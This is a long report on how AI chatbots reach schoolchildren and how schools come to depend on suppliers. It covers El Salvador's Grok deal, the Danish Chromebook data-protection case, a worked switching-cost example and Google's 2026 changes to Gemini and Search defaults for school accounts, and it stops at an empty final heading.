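# When one company's AI model shapes what millions of schoolchildren learn

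## How a company's AI model reaches pupils

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok write answers to questions people ask in ordinary language. Over the past few years schools have begun to give them to pupils and teachers, sometimes one district at a time and sometimes, at least on paper, across a whole country at once. A handful of companies, most of them American, build the AI inside these products. Schools therefore again face the question of who decides what children hear about matters on which adults disagree, and how many children hear it from the same source.

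In this report, the model is the trained AI system that produces the answers, such as Gemini, GPT, Claude or Grok. The supplier is the company that sells or gives a product to schools, whether or not it built the model the product uses. In the United States, the customer is usually a district, the local public body that runs schools.

### From the question to the answer

A thirteen-year-old American might type "Why did the Civil War start?" on a school laptop. Historians overwhelmingly consider slavery the central cause, but replies can still differ in what they mention first, how much space they give to states' rights, and whether they offer an explanation or only ask the pupil a question in return. Several layers, controlled by different people, lie between the question and the reply.

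The district owns the pupil's laptop and decides which sites and programs will open on it. Blocking chatbots therefore prevents the pupil from asking one a question on the laptop, but the district has no such control over the pupil's own phone.

The company that makes the browser, search page or classroom software decides where AI appears on the screen. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* reports that Google's Gemini can appear when pupils search on school Chromebooks, the inexpensive laptops that run Google's operating system. Pupils can therefore use a chatbot without meaning to.

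School software usually also has an administrator's page where district staff can switch features on or off, often by age group. The supplier chooses the default settings, which apply in every district whose staff don't change them.

Next, a supplier or school gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the pupil types anything. The pupil normally never sees them. A system prompt might tell the model to write for a reader of thirteen, to stay on schoolwork, or to withhold direct answers. A model told to withhold direct answers might respond to the Civil War question with "What do you already know about the election of 1860?" Estonia asked for something similar. Singer (2026), in *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns*, reported that researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to change its Estonian school service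 so that it would respond to pupils with questions. Singer does not say whether they did this through a system prompt. Either way, a small country got a large supplier to change how its service teaches, which is different from changing what the model tends to say about history.

Some products also run a web search and pass the pages they find to the model along with the question. The search company's ranking and the people who wrote the pages then also shape the answer. A reply based on a museum's page about secession will read differently from one based on a Confederate heritage group's page.

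The last layer is the model itself. Its developer chose the text it learned from, then trained it further by rewarding some kinds of answer over others. Nobody at the school can undo that training. A district can turn the tool off, and a system prompt can change its manner, but hardly any administrators write instructions about the causes of the Civil War. When the other layers don't address a topic, the model's training determines what the pupil reads first. A value choice is a decision about what a model says, stresses, balances or refuses when facts alone do not settle the matter.

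The number of organizations that share control, and how they divide it, depends on the product. When a pupil uses Gemini on a Chromebook, Google supplies the operating system, the browser, the model, and usually the search engine, while the district controls the device rules and settings.

### Four routes into schools

The Chromebook case shows the first route, in which AI arrives inside software the school already uses. This requires no new contract or public debate, and it is hard to reverse. In 2026 New York City's school district blocked AI for roughly 600,000 pupils up to eighth grade, and Los Angeles imposed a moratorium on school devices for the 2026–27 year. Axios noted that such bans may be difficult to enforce because the AI is already embedded in classroom technology. Other districts adopted the chatbots openly. Miami-Dade, the third-largest American school system, rolled out Gemini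 to more than 100,000 high school pupils, as Singer reported, while neighbouring Broward County gave Microsoft's Copilot to thousands of teachers and staff.

The second route, which gets the most news coverage, is a national agreement with one company. A single agreement can give every public-school pupil in a country access to the same model.

On the third route, a learning company builds a tutor or study tool on a model that another company trained. What looks like an example comes from Peru, where an AI maths tutor and a career coach have reached about 4,500 pupils in 85 Lima schools since 2025, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026). The partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and uDocz, a Peruvian study platform. In this kind of arrangement, the learning company picks the model and writes the system prompt, and it can switch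 models without the pupil noticing. The tutor's brand gives little indication of whose value choices shaped the model, and several competing tutors may run on the same one.

The fourth route is a service that the state runs itself, such as the one El Salvador announced in August 2025. El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Launches Sovereign AI Tutor Program to Revolutionize Public Education* (2025) described a locally developed tutor under the National Agency for Artificial Intelligence, due in public schools by the second quarter of 2026, with all data processed inside the country. The agency would tailor it to the country's "educational needs and values". Someone still has to choose the values in a state-run service, and the government makes that choice. In December 2025 the same government announced an agreement with a foreign company.

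### What governments announced and what pupils got

On 11 December 2025, Elon Musk's AI firm xAI (2025) said it would deploy its model, Grok, in more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador over two years, reaching over one million pupils. Grok would tutor pupils in line with the curriculum and adjust to each pupil's pace. xAI and the government would develop the system together and produce datasets and methods to guide the use of AI in classrooms elsewhere. In the same announcement, President Nayib Bukele described his country as "a testbed for innovation". The Associated Press, reporting the deal in Newsday, noted that xAI had earlier that year removed Grok posts that appeared to praise Hitler.

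A year on, there is plenty of evidence that a school reform is under way but very little about Grok's part in it. At the end of August 2026 Musk wrote on X that Grok was "providing schooling in El Salvador", and Bukele replied that great news would follow within a week. Martínez (2026) covered the exchange in *Bukele anticipa "noticias fantásticas" sobre Grok en escuelas*. Bukele's news was that pupils in 171 pilot schools with AI tutors had scored close to the German and Swedish averages for reading, mathematics and science in the 2022 round of PISA, the international test of fifteen-year-olds. He also said, as Minero (2026) reports in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*, that the pilot had run for a little over a year, that the programme had already spread to more than 1,000 schools, and that it would reach every public school within 18 months. That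 deadline falls around March 2028, a few months after xAI's two years run out.

The scores are real, but they are weak evidence about AI tutors and weaker evidence about Grok. They come from 1,198 pupils who sat PISA for Schools, a version of the test for individual schools. *Nayib Bukele* (El Salvador in English, 2026) reports that the government picked the 171 schools for connectivity, infrastructure, teacher readiness and willingness to take part. Schools with those advantages might well have outscored the rest anyway. After criticism, Bukele said that the results do not describe the national average and that the tutors alone do not explain them, since the pilot schools also got infrastructure, connectivity and teacher training (Carranza, *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*, 2026).

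The pilot had run for a little over a year by the summer of 2026, so it began before the xAI agreement. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026), published in October, traces the reform back to ten schools in 2024. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) lists Grok as one of three developers involved, alongside Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs. There seems to be no public count of how many pupils use Grok itself.

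The October figures were 1,000 schools and an aim of about 500,000 pupils, half the number of pupils xAI had announced, though the two announcements may describe different programmes. El Salvador has the most sweeping one-company announcement, but its classrooms have several suppliers. *El Salvador's Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration* (Galdamez, 2025) reports that another Salvadoran school programme runs on Google's platforms under a government agreement. In March 2026 the World Bank (2026) approved a US$501 million loan for digital learning in Salvadoran public schools, covering grades 2 to 11 and running to 2031. Its announcement names no AI company.

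How much a value choice could matter also depends on what pupils do with the tutor. Minero describes a tutor that sets exercises, answers questions, repeats explanations and adapts the work to each pupil's level, with examples from arithmetic and reading comprehension. A general chatbot that takes any question has many more occasions to frame a war or a revolution than a tutor that covers only fractions. It is unclear from the public accounts which kind of tool most Salvadoran pupils have.

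In the United Arab Emirates, the announcements are more about training than about giving every child a chatbot, and their figures differ. On 3 November 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it would train 175,000 students and 39,000 teachers through the private school group GEMS and the education authorities of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Two days later, Microsoft (2025) promised to train more than 30,000 educators and 70,000 students over the following year. Computer Weekly reported a programme for more than 250,000 students, educators and faculty members, including 150,000 pupils in GEMS schools. These totals probably overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once.

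The follow-up has mostly involved teachers. In July 2026 Zawya's *Alef Education, Microsoft empower 25,000 educators across UAE* described an AI literacy programme run by Microsoft and the learning company Alef Education. The Emirates have not settled on one company's model. *From ChatGPT to Canva* (Ata, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the education ministry listed twelve AI tools for classrooms, including ChatGPT, Gemini, the design program Canva, and Falcon, a model developed in Abu Dhabi.

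Kazakhstan's agreement is narrower still. A financial services company there arranged with OpenAI to provide ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities, to 165,000 educators, a figure that does not include pupils. A model can still reach pupils when a teacher uses it to draft a worksheet on the Second World War, but the teacher reads the text first and can change it. The same is true in Iceland and India. In Iceland, Singer found several hundred teachers trying out Gemini or Claude while officials were keeping pupils from using the chatbots for now. In India, OpenAI has pledged ChatGPT to teachers in government schools.

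Of the three national agreements, only El Salvador's included a promise to give a country's pupils one company's chatbot, and the number of pupils who have it is unknown. Miami-Dade's figure of 100,000 is more reliable than xAI's figure of one million.

### What pupils use on their own

There are fewer counts of pupils who use AI than of pupils who are due to get it. In Estonia, a poll found that more than 90 percent of high school pupils were already using chatbots such as ChatGPT for schoolwork. Singer cited the poll in January 2026 as one of the reasons for AI Leap, the country's national programme, so pupils were using chatbots before the official service began. "Using" could mean anything from daily to twice a year, and because Estonia is small and highly digital, its figure may not carry over to El Salvador or Florida.

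American evidence from 2026 is more indirect. In an NPR/Ipsos poll reported by Axios, 55 percent of teachers said pupils mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and more than half said their school had given them no guidance on how to handle it. Teachers rarely see the AI conversations behind the essays they receive, so their answers are informed opinion rather than a measure of use. Still, the poll suggests that pupils often use AI in ways their school hasn't arranged.

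Pupils also use chatbots outside school, which limits how much any school default can explain about what they learn. If a pupil asks the school's service one question in five and asks a phone app the rest, the district's settings and the school's system prompt affect a fifth of that pupil's questions. Banning chatbots on school devices would not stop the pupil from using the phone app. A study comparing the beliefs of pupils in two districts with different school chatbots would have to account for pupils in both districts using the same apps at home.

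But the limit applies much less to the model than to the school's layers. A pupil who uses Gemini in class and at home uses a model with the same training in both places, whatever settings the district has chosen. Using AI outside school exposes pupils to different value choices only when they use another company's model, and the Estonian figure does not show how many do.

### One choice for everyone

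The concern is that one party makes a value choice once, and it then applies to every pupil whose question reaches that model, unless another layer changes the answer. This can happen even if the party doesn't intend to persuade anybody. Someone has to decide whether a model asked about the Civil War, abortion or a border dispute will give a verdict, set out several views or decline, and each of these is a value choice.

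An AI model differs from an opinionated teacher in scale. A history teacher with an odd view of secession may reach 150 pupils a year, and another teacher at the same school may hold a different view. Across a country, these leanings partly offset each other, and pupils who change classes notice that adults disagree. But a model's leaning is the same in every classroom that uses it.

Uniformity by itself is not new, because textbooks already work in a similar way. A few publishers dominate many markets, and in some countries a ministry issues one book per grade to every child. Children have long learned history from a single source that someone else selected. El Salvador planned six million updated textbooks alongside its AI tools, according to Galdamez.

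A printed textbook stays the same until a new edition comes out. A parent, historian or reporter can get a copy and quote it at a school board meeting, where everyone can turn to the same paragraph. A chatbot's reply appears on one child's screen. It varies with the wording of the question, sometimes differs even when the question is identical, and may change when the supplier updates the product. The system prompt behind it is often confidential.

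A pupil can ask a chatbot, but not a textbook, for the opposing case or the evidence behind a sentence. Outsiders can also question many of the models that pupils use, though perhaps not the version a school has configured. But even asking a chatbot the Civil War question a hundred times gives only a sample of what it tells pupils, whereas a textbook chapter is the same for every pupil who has the book.

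## How schools come to depend on one supplier

A district that dislikes a history textbook can keep using it until the next order, then buy a different one. Replacing the company that supplies its pupils' laptops, accounts and chatbot is much harder. Economists use the term lock-in for when leaving a supplier is so expensive or difficult that the customer stays despite preferring an alternative. A locked-in district has to accept value choices it dislikes, including those the supplier makes years after the district signed up.

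### From a free account to a weak hand

Lock-in usually starts with a good offer. Google and Microsoft both give schools a free package of email, storage, video calls and office software. Veale, in *Schools must resist big EdTech*, an essay mainly about British and Dutch schools, points out that a school can hardly justify paying for a separate email system when one comes free with its classroom software. Devices are cheap too. Vander Ark (2017), in *Survey Says*, put the price of a Chromebook at just under $200 and argued that the big technology companies used schools to win young users rather than to make a profit. He thought the free tools had also made it harder for smaller firms to sell learning platforms by subscription. If so, a district that later wants to switch has fewer alternatives.

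Every pupil gets a login for the package, and soon the same login opens the maths program and the reading app, because the makers of other classroom software connect their products to whatever system schools already have. Dutch educational software companies agreed to common rules meant to make their products work together. According to Veale, Google and Microsoft got round the rules by becoming the services pupils use to sign in.

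Teachers build up worksheets, marked assignments and routines that work in one system and that they would have to redo in another. When the free version no longer meets a school's needs, paying for the upgrade is easier than examining every option.

Districts lose technical expertise more slowly. If the supplier manages the laptops remotely and answers the support calls, a district struggles to justify paying its own technicians. Those who remain tend to become "licence managers", a phrase Veale takes from the researchers Balayn and Gürses. They know how to run the supplier's product but may never have run anything else, and the supplier's support staff are unlikely to suggest moving to a competitor.

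By then the district has little bargaining power. It can object to a new contract term, but both sides know it won't leave over one. Veale bases this account on cases and other scholars' work, and doesn't follow a group of schools from their first free accounts through later renewals. Each step is plausible, but it is unknown how many districts have gone through all of them.

### How far Google's products have spread

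Laptops and tablets are now nearly universal in American schools. Alaimo's *So why do schools keep giving kids devices?* cites a 2025 survey by the federal National Center for Education Statistics in which 88 percent of public schools issued a device to every pupil.

The number of Chromebooks among these is harder to establish. *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access to Google's search feature* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Chromebooks made up more than half of the devices sent to classrooms by 2017. Its source is a May 2017 New York Times article, which relied on the market-research firm Futuresource Consulting. Futuresource found that 58 percent of the 12.6 million mobile devices shipped to American schools in 2016 were Chromebooks. The figure covers one year's shipments a decade ago, so it doesn't show what share of the devices in classrooms today are Chromebooks.

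Rogelberg also gives a newer figure, that education makes up 60 percent of the Chromebook market. This is different from Chromebooks' share of school devices, and the figure comes from a statistics page on a website about Linux. If it is roughly right, Google's laptop business depends heavily on schools, and large districts may have more leverage than they think.

Vander Ark reported an *Education Week* survey in which almost seven in ten American educators used Google's productivity tools. In February 2021 Google said that, by its own count, more than 150 million pupils, teachers and school leaders worldwide were using Classroom, its program for setting and collecting work, up from 40 million a year earlier. The pandemic had moved much of the world's schooling online during that year, and some of those users may have stopped using Classroom when schools reopened.

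A November 2020 Google presentation, since filed in a federal court case, described the benefit of introducing children to the company's products at school: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." NBC News reported on the court documents in January 2026. Another slide referred to a "pipeline of future users", according to Starry Hope's *Google Sees Chromebooks in Schools as a 'Pipeline of Future Users.'* Starry Hope recommends Chromebooks and discloses a financial interest in their sales, so it had no obvious reason to make Google look worse.

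A Google spokesperson replied that the documents "mischaracterized our work". The reply is odd because the slides were Google's own, though a slide can be one team's sales pitch rather than company policy. The presentation is evidence of what somebody at Google hoped for, but it doesn't establish that children who learn on Chromebooks stay with Google as adults.

### When the terms change

Google used to give education accounts unlimited free storage. In February 2021 it announced that each school system or university would instead share 100 terabytes, and the limit took effect for existing customers in July 2022. For a district of 50,000 pupils this works out at 2 gigabytes each, which is plenty for essays but not for many video projects. Districts that needed more space could delete files, buy a paid edition or switch to another supplier, but switching would have meant moving all their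 stored work.

Chromebooks also have an expiry date, after which Google stops sending software updates. The laptop still works but no longer gets security fixes, so a careful district replaces it. In April 2023 the U.S. Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, published a report on the working laptops that schools had to discard for this reason. That September Google extended updates to ten years from a model's release. The timing suggests that bad publicity helped, and it may have achieved what no single district could have by asking.

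### The Danish Chromebook case

Denmark has the best-documented attempt to make a school supplier change its terms. Municipalities run the public schools there, as districts do in the United States. In 2019 a father in Helsingør found his eight-year-old son's name and school visible on YouTube. The Local (2024) reports that a friend had borrowed the boy's school computer and posted a message. According to the Danish news service DKNyt, an official at the data-protection regulator later explained that the laptops had to be configured by hand, but that most municipalities had given them out with the default settings.

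In July 2022 the regulator, Datatilsynet, banned Helsingør from processing pupils' data with Chromebooks and Google Workspace, the package that includes email, documents and Classroom (Datatilsynet, 2024). Eight weeks later it suspended the ban and instead ordered the municipality to work out what the products did with the data. It soon gave the same orders to 52 other municipalities, bringing the total to a little over half of those in the country. Their national association, KL, replied for all 53 and delivered its full reply, with 32 annexes, in June 2023. In its ruling of 30 January 2024, the regulator remarked that the municipalities should have done this work before they started using the products.

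The January 2024 ruling concerned Google's use of pupils' data for its own purposes. Danish school law allowed municipalities to share the data so that Google could deliver the service and keep it secure and reliable, but did not clearly allow them to share it for improving Workspace, measuring the performance of Google's browser and operating system, or developing new features for them. Datatilsynet gave the municipalities until 1 August to comply and suggested three ways: they could stop the data flows, Google could refrain from using the data for its own purposes, or parliament could change the law. Google would probably have had to build a way to stop the flows, so the municipalities couldn't have done even that on their own. Ignoring the order could have brought a fine or up to six months in prison.

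Google gave way before the deadline. In Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 211 (Alm. del)* (2024), the justice minister told parliament that Google had agreed with KL to stop using the data for these purposes, and that the regulator had found on 10 July that this satisfied the order. The regulator still required municipalities to shut off services that processed data in countries without protection equivalent to the EU's. Municipalities also had to be able to suspend or stop using the service if a change in its terms put it in breach of the law, which a locked-in customer cannot do. One of the regulator's specialists told DKNyt that they also needed sensible ways of checking that Google kept to the contract.

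According to Goldschmieding (2026), in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark*, the regulator issued "serious criticism" of 51 municipalities on 29 January 2026 over pupils' data that Google's subcontractors handled outside the EU. The regulator added that the municipalities could have avoided the case by making the necessary assessments before they bought the products. The criticism came more than six years after the father's complaint. It was directed at the municipalities, which own the schools, and not at Google, because European law makes the body that chooses a product responsible for how that product handles data.

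### Five kinds of lock-in

The January 2024 ruling caused panic in Danish local government, according to the University of Copenhagen's *New research warns of digital dependency in primary schools* (2025). Two researchers there, Lucas Cone and Signe Sophus Lai, used the case to study how a welfare state comes to depend on a private company's infrastructure. Over half of Denmark's public schools use Chromebooks. Cone and Lai argue that the problem goes deeper than data protection, and they identify five types of lock-in.

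Data lock-in means that schools come to rely on Google's systems, which collect and use information about pupils and teachers. This fits well with the municipalities' long struggle to describe where that information went.

Political lock-in arises when digital tools become part of a government's modernisation plans. A politician who has presented laptops for every child as progress will find it awkward to take them back, whatever they cost.

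Regulatory lock-in comes from laws that lag behind the technology and are hard to enforce against global companies. In Denmark, enforcement took years, but it got Google to change what it did with the data.

Discursive lock-in comes from how people argue. Cone and Lai describe a debate in which the choice is Chromebooks or blackboards, so nobody considers other laptops or software. Kommunen, a Danish local-government newspaper, ran an opinion article with a headline question about going back to chalk and blackboard. The article warned of expensive equipment that schools might not be able to use.

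Temporal lock-in means that the longer schools use a technology, the harder it becomes to change. It seems to describe how the other four types grow rather than being a separate type.

A case study of one supplier in one country can distinguish the kinds of dependence but can't measure how much each contributes. The political and discursive kinds also stretch the usual definition, which assumes a customer who would prefer something else but can't afford it. If officials think the only alternative is a blackboard, they never form that preference, so a price cut on rival products wouldn't help them.

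It is also unclear how many Danish municipalities wanted to leave Google, and KL negotiated to stay. Switching suppliers would not by itself have solved the legal problem for those that planned to move to Microsoft 365. IAPP's *Denmark's DPA explains system migration concerns following Chromebook case* (2024) reported that the regulator had told them in February 2024 they would have to deal with a "corresponding issue" there.

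A similar dispute in the Netherlands was resolved faster. In May 2021 the Dutch regulator warned that schools could not use Google Workspace in the coming school year. SIVON, a cooperative of school boards, and its counterpart for universities then negotiated with Google. Veale reports that Google had been processing personal data for 33 purposes of its own, and that it agreed to process the data for only three, on schools' instructions. The agreement seems to have applied only in the Netherlands. Three years later the Danes were still disputing much the same issues with Google.

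In both countries, schools bargained together while a regulator threatened to stop them using the product. Veale concludes that collective action needs a credible threat of withdrawal, and the Danish outcome supports this. But the threat came from data-protection law, and he notes that a supplier can damage schools' independence without breaking any clear rule. A district unhappy with how a chatbot explains the Civil War would usually have no regulator to support it.

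### What leaving would cost a district of 50,000 pupils

Leaving pays only if the yearly savings and other benefits, summed over the contract, exceed the one-off costs of moving. In symbols:

T × (s + b) > M + R + D

T is the length of the contract in years, s is the yearly saving in fees, and b is the yearly value of any other benefits. M, R and D are the costs of migration, retraining and devices.

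All figures in this example are round-number assumptions. The district has 50,000 pupils, 3,500 teachers and a five-year contract. Moving accounts, files and settings to a new supplier costs $20 per pupil, or $1.0 million. Each teacher spends 12 hours learning the new system, at $50 an hour, which adds $2.1 million. The new supplier charges $4 less per pupil per year, which saves the district $200,000 a year, or $1.0 million over the contract. A new laptop costs $300.

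The fee savings cover less than a third of the cost of migration and retraining, excluding any laptop purchases. The last column shows how much the other benefits would have to be worth for the district to break even.

| What happens to the laptops (all figures assumed) | Device cost | Total one-off cost | Other benefits needed, per pupil per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils keep them and use the new software in a browser | $0 | $3.1 million | $8.40 |
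| The district waits until they are due for replacement, and the new type costs $50 more | $2.5 million | $5.6 million | $18.40 |
| The district replaces them halfway through their lives, losing $150 of value on each | $7.5 million | $10.6 million | $38.40 |
| The district replaces them when almost new | $15.0 million | $18.1 million | $68.40 |

The break-even figure depends most on what is done with the laptops, which can change it by up to $60 per pupil per year. Doubling the migration cost adds only $4, and doubling the retraining cost adds $8.40. If the present supplier's package is free, switching may save no fees, which adds another $4.

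A district that wants to leave Google should therefore do so when its laptops are wearing out, or find a supplier whose software runs on the ones it has. Google's ten years of updates save districts money, but they also give districts fewer cheap opportunities to leave, because laptops need replacing less often. Another opportunity may be coming, since Computerworld's *Google klar med efterfølgeren til Chromebook* (2026) describes the first five models of the Googlebook, the Chromebook's successor. If schools have to learn a new kind of machine anyway, leaving Google will take less extra effort.

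If the contract runs for three years instead of five, the cheapest option in the table would need other benefits of about $16.70 per pupil per year, because the district has less time to recover its costs. Short contracts therefore make leaving a supplier harder to justify in a budget, even though their terms make it easier to leave.

The other benefits are the hardest input to estimate because they have no listed price. They might include better teaching, stronger privacy or more say over what a chatbot tells pupils. Two school boards with identical budgets could reasonably value them very differently.

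### The case for a single supplier

Some districts stay with one company because it serves them well. Free software and cheap laptops helped American schools give a device to children whose families could not afford one, as Vander Ark acknowledged while complaining about the effect on competition. A single supplier also means one login for pupils, one kind of laptop for technicians to repair and one company to ring when something breaks.

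Security may be the strongest reason schools come to depend on one supplier. When Veale wrote, ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, had been increasing every year in British education. He accepts that remotely managed services look attractive to schools facing these attacks. A large company can also test and repair software for all its customers at once. Schools that assemble their own mix of systems have to employ someone who understands it. Veale wants schools to build alternatives, but he warns against underestimating that difficulty.

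Products are also easier to check when there are fewer of them. Norway's data-protection regulator, also called Datatilsynet, inspected schools in 50 municipalities in 2025 and found that the schools had not properly assessed hundreds of digital tools before using them. Several municipalities asked for stronger coordination. In Denmark, 53 municipalities depended on the same company's products, so they had a common interest in bargaining with it and could share one assessment and one negotiator. Their regulator encouraged them to pool the work.

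Most of these advantages apply to laptops, logins and storage, and less clearly to the model. A second company's chatbot that used the same login would need its own safety and privacy checks, but not a second kind of laptop or another place to keep homework.

### Whether AI makes leaving harder or easier

A chatbot on its own should be fairly cheap to replace, because pupils use it in much the same way whichever company built the model. If the district in the example changed only its chatbot, and each teacher needed two hours of training instead of twelve, the cost would be $350,000, or $1.40 per pupil per year over five years. This estimate also rests on assumed figures, but it is far below anything in the table.

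Switching suppliers gets harder as the chatbot learns about its users. A tutor with a two-year record of a pupil's mistakes in fractions can pick exercises that a new tutor would have to find by trial and error. Teachers may also write instructions for their own tutors, such as which hints to give and when to hold back an answer. They can copy those instructions into another company's product, but a different model may follow them differently, so somebody has to test them again. Stored work and habits also tie schools to older software, but with a chatbot they may be harder to move.

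Writing before AI was common in classrooms, Veale expected it to make the large education companies even larger because few companies could afford to train the models. Those few have since competed on price and quality, giving schools several chatbots to choose from. But the companies that own the devices and accounts schools use keep an advantage that a better model can't easily overcome. In *The backend of public AI*, Otto, Lai and Flensburg therefore look for dependence in the infrastructure and markets beneath Danish public AI projects instead of treating AI as a single product.

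Who can replace the model depends on how it reached the school. A district that uses a learning company's tutor may be locked in to the tutor, while the learning company can still change the model inside it. A company that supplies everything from the laptop to the model can bundle its products, offering one only with another, so that a district refusing the chatbot would lose something teachers rely on. The district might then be unable to drop the model even if it found an excellent replacement.

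Being able to swap models easily doesn't necessarily give the school more control. If a learning company changes models to save money, the value choices behind its tutor can change without any decision by the district.

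## How a supplier changes what every school gets: Google's Gemini and Search in 2026

Even if a district chooses its supplier carefully, a few years later its pupils may have a product that nobody there chose. In August 2026, Google changed pupils' school accounts to put its Gemini chatbot beside the homework of many younger pupils unless their schools had objected. Three months later, it announced that in early 2027 it will switch off both Gemini and Google Search in pupils' school accounts until schools ask for them.

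### What Google switched on in August

On 4 August Google (2026) announced that Gemini in Classroom, a tab inside Google Classroom, would open to students of all ages, on the web from 10 August and on mobile devices a week later. Pupils can use the tab to turn a teacher's materials into flashcards or practice quizzes, or open "Learn with Gemini" from an assignment that is due soon. This change was narrower than the one described in news reports, which said that Google had turned Gemini on for many K-12 pupils (kindergarten to the end of high school).

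Pupils got the tab only if Classroom listed them as students, the setting for Gemini in Classroom was on, and the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook or both were on. The Gemini app is Google's general chatbot, and Gemini Notebook makes study guides from documents. Google's new default turned the Classroom setting on for every age. Where administrators had already turned it off for pupils, it stayed off, according to Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*.

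In April, Google (2026) still restricted the tab to users whom their institution had designated as 18 or over. Google treats every account at a primary or secondary school as under 18 unless an administrator marks it otherwise, so few pupils can have had access to the tab.

The age limit applied to the tab, not the Gemini chatbot, though some coverage confused the two. Ortutay (2026) wrote in *Google will cut off search access for students*, an Associated Press story, that until August Google had allowed Gemini only for students 18 or older. But according to *Google Workspace for K-12*, a guide from LHRIC, a regional technology centre for New York schools, Google had opened the Gemini app to all ages in 2025. Before that, users had to be at least 13. Miami-Dade's high school pupils also had Gemini well before August 2026.

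For a twelve-year-old whose school had allowed the app, the August change moved Gemini from a separate site to a button beside the homework. That probably increases use, since the pupil no longer has to look for it. The change didn't give the chatbot to pupils whose schools had refused it.

Some schools that "allowed" the app may not have decided to. In February 2025, Google told schools in *How we're working to keep students safe in the AI age* that Gemini was off for teenage students until administrators turned it on. Later that year, it said it would turn on the app and the Notebook for schools that didn't opt out by 1 August. That would have counted districts that had never considered the question as having agreed. Google didn't follow through at the time, according to *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* by Torney, who assesses AI products at Common Sense Media,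 an American organisation that rates media and technology for children.

Google published the August notice six days before the tab appeared, when many American schools were on holiday or just reopening. Torney notes that several administrators told the New York Times they had learned of the change only afterwards. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) describes a principal who found out from a news story. Google said its notice had given schools time to prepare. Administrators who read the notice in time and wanted to exclude only under-18s had to put those students' accounts in a separate group and turn the setting off for that group.

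### The November announcement

In early September New York City and Los Angeles restricted pupils' use of AI. On 3 November Google reversed its August default. Phillips (2026), the head of Google's education business, announced the new approach in *Designing responsible AI for learning*. Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Search will be off for K-12 accounts until an administrator turns them on. Rogelberg reports that the change will take effect early in 2027.

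Administrators will be able to turn Gemini and Search on or off separately, but they won't be able to offer Search without its AI features. The main ones are AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above the links, and AI Mode, a version of Search that works like a chatbot.

Schools that turn Search on will be able to choose between two versions, according to *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* (Ross, 2026). One includes AI Overviews and open-ended chat. The other replaces the chat with Guided Learning, which leads pupils through a problem with questions. Ross, an educator who has promoted classroom technology since 1994, bases this on press reports and advises schools to confirm the settings before planning around them.

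| Setting from early 2027 | What the school gains | What the school loses |
|---|---|---|
| Everything off (the default) | No Google chatbot or AI search through pupils' school accounts; Classroom, Docs and Drive still work | Google Search and Guided Learning; staff must find and check another search engine |
| Search with AI Overviews and AI Mode | The search engine pupils and teachers already know | Control over whether pupils meet an AI-written answer before they reach a source |
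| Search with Guided Learning | Search with a tutor that asks questions in place of open-ended chat | Search without AI, and the choice of how the AI teaches |

The third row is the least settled. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reported in November that Guided Learning in Search began as a pilot for selected American schools. It is unclear whether AI Overviews will stay above the links in that version.

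Turning Search off will also restrict pupils more than it did. Under the arrangement described in Google's July 2026 help page *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, pupils whose school had turned Search off could still see AI Overviews, much as if they had signed out. Under the new policy, Ross writes, they will see a message that the service is unavailable through their school account.

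Google still held to the plan on 1 December, when *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) described growing opposition from large districts.

### What a default decides

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 districts, staff in 600 look at a new setting, and half of those districts want the tool. Staff in the other 400 never look. If the supplier leaves the tool on by default, 700 districts end up with it, made up of the 300 that want it and the 400 that never looked. If the supplier leaves it off, only 300 do. The difference is 400 districts whatever the other 600 prefer, so a default's effect depends on how many customers never look at the setting.

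In the Danish Chromebook case, most municipalities reportedly left the default settings in place, which gives a rough idea of how common that can be. This is based on one official's account rather than a count, and staff may watch a chatbot more closely than they watched YouTube profiles. District size probably matters too, because a large American district employs people who read suppliers' notices, while a district with three schools may have one technician.

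Schools were likely to leave the August default in place. It came at short notice, during or just after the holidays. The setting was several menus deep in the administrator's page, and nothing stopped working if nobody checked it.

The new November default should keep Gemini and the Notebook from pupils in districts that never considered them, but it will work differently for Search. If Search stops loading, teachers will quickly call the district office, so few districts will leave it off through oversight. The default will mostly force administrators to choose among options set by Google.

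### What bundling adds

Google bundles AI Overviews with Search and offers no separate switch for them, so a district that wants to refuse them has to move to its next-best search engine. It will do so only if its objection to AI summaries outweighs its preference for Google over the alternatives, so a district that mildly dislikes them will put up with them.

Switching search engines should cost a district little money, because a search engine stores no homework and runs on the laptops the district already has. If each teacher in the earlier example district needed one hour to adapt, the switch would cost $175,000, or $3.50 per pupil. Replacing Google's whole package would cost $62 per pupil, not counting any new laptops.

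Finding a substitute may be harder than paying for one. Ross notes that districts would have to check a rival's AI features, its privacy practices and whether it works with their systems. If the rival also had AI summaries, the district would face the same problem with another company's value choices. Some search engines let users switch the summaries off, and Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search is failing kids* mentions these search engines as an option for families.

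In November, Google also began introducing settings that save pupils' search history and can use it to personalise results. An explanation of a science topic, for example, might draw on the pupil's earlier questions. Administrators can disable the personalisation for under-18s. But Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* explains that they have to turn off Search itself to stop Google saving pupils' search history across a district. Pupils can turn their own history off. Schools in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, Britain and Nigeria won't get these settings until 2027.

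### Google's reasons

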